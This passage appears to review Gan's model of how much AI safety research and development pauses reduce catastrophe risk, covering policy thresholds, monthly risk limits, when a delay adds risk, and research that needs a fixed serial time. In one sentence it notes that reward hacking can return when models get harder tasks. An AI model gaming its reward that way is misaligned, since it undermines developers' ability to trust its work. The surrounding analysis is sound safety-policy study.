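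This policy needs a productivity of 0.69. Using an eighth of the computing power for capabilities slows safety research slightly, which raises the requirement by about 3%. Advancing at the original pace also makes the last step twice as dangerous as running the final model, so the laboratory needs one more halving, for a total of 6.8, which adds about 17%. Together, these increases raise the requirement from 0.57 to 0.69. Gan does not know whether some other policy would work at a productivity between those two values.

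| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Risk at the assumed productivity | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | breaks the risk limit | 75% | none |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power for safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest policy of this kind if research is at least as productive as assumed | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

If productivity is only 0.69, the policy in the second row leaves a risk of 8%. Gan compares this with the 75% risk at full speed, but the risk at full speed would also be higher if safety research were that unproductive, so the comparison understates the policy's benefit.

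The 13% loss over five years includes 30 months in which customers get no service. The loss is this small only because computing power keeps growing, so most of the five-year value comes near the end. A company that stopped serving customers for two and a half years might not survive to provide that value. In the third row, the laboratory does only safety research for seven and a half months, and customers lose about half of the first two years' services.

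### Where the numbers come from

Gan's inputs are judgments, as the paper stresses. The 18 months, the 75% and 40% risks, and the year a rival would need to catch up all come from the AI Futures Project, which offered its takeoff and risk figures only as an example.

The productivity of safety research is even less certain, because nobody has measured it. Gan inferred it by treating the fall in risk from 75% to 40% as the result of a 12-month pause with 5% of computing power going to safety research. This requires each month of such research to remove 8.3% of all later danger. So the model shows what follows if the AI Futures Project's guesses are right, but it isn't separate evidence that a year of research would cut the risk that much.

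Some results change little when the guesses change. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same whether the risk at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5%, provided that the government tightens its limit in proportion. If takeoff takes 36 months at full speed, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the policy then reduces services over five years by 43%.

The results of slowing capabilities depend heavily on whether early research still works on later models. If half of the knowledge becomes useless as AI advances over the period, Gan's policy needs a productivity of 1.07, more than the model assumes. Such losses are plausible. For example, reward hacking can return when developers give a model harder tasks.

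Such losses also make it less attractive to do all the research first. If research also becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time for a 12-month pause is about nine months in. A pause then reduces the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. This supports the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down later, but the gain is small, and neither pause would meet the monthly limit.

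### When slowing down adds to the risk

A delay can increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing. People spend longer running each model, which adds danger, and moving to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed.

Suppose AI advances through ten levels. Each step up adds 0.02 to the total danger, and each month at a level adds 0.01. At one month per level, the total is 10 × (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.3, which means a 26% chance of catastrophe. At two months per level, it is 0.4, or 33%. The slower path is safer only if the extra research removes more than a quarter of the danger. (These numbers are invented.)

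When safety research is assumed to be useless in Gan's model, limiting capabilities research to 7.7% of computing power raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies use old AI models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because this slows progress most near the end, when the AI models are most dangerous.

A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything from it. The early models are fairly safe to run, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later spends less time at the dangerous levels. This result assumes that advancing twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If haste causes more accidents than that, the pause could raise the risk instead. A pause that starts after about the thirteenth month raises the risk even under this assumption.

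A monthly risk limit has a similar weakness. If research is a quarter as productive as assumed, obeying the limit adds more than four years, and total risk is 0.7 to 20 percentage points higher than at full speed, depending on how Gan sets the baseline. Even over the planned 30 months, a laboratory could stay just below the limit every month and still have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Research that takes a fixed time

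For the question of lead times, the most important omission from Gan's model is a minimum serial time. Safety research in the model starts to reduce the danger on the first day and continues smoothly, and no piece of work has to be finished before it provides any protection. The model does include diminishing returns to computing power, so raising safety research's share from 5% to 100% makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

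Serial research may provide little or no protection until the last step is done. Suppose a remedy needs a fixed number of months, whatever the computing power, and work starts at the beginning of Gan's period:

| Time the remedy needs | Ready at full speed (18 months) | Ready with a year's delay (30 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | yes | yes |
| 24 months | no | yes |
| 36 months | no | no |

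A remedy that needs between 18 and 30 months would be ready in time only with a year's delay. If the remedy needs longer, the delay only gives people more time with dangerous models, just as it would if research achieved nothing. Soares's 25-year pieces of research could not be finished under any of the domestic proposals, but an agreement lasting decades might allow enough time.

Serial research also makes it hard to tell whether a delay is working. Gan recommends measuring how much safety research reduces the danger, because better evidence would let a government make promises that require it to give up less. But after a year without results, a remedy that needs two years looks the same as one that needs three, or one that will never work. A government would have little evidence from the research itself when deciding whether to extend the delay.

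The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules, that assessors can measure the risk, and that the danger ends when the period does. It further assumes that safety knowledge protects every AI model as soon as researchers have it. That may be nearly true within one company, but other developers would need to adopt the same methods before their models became as dangerous.
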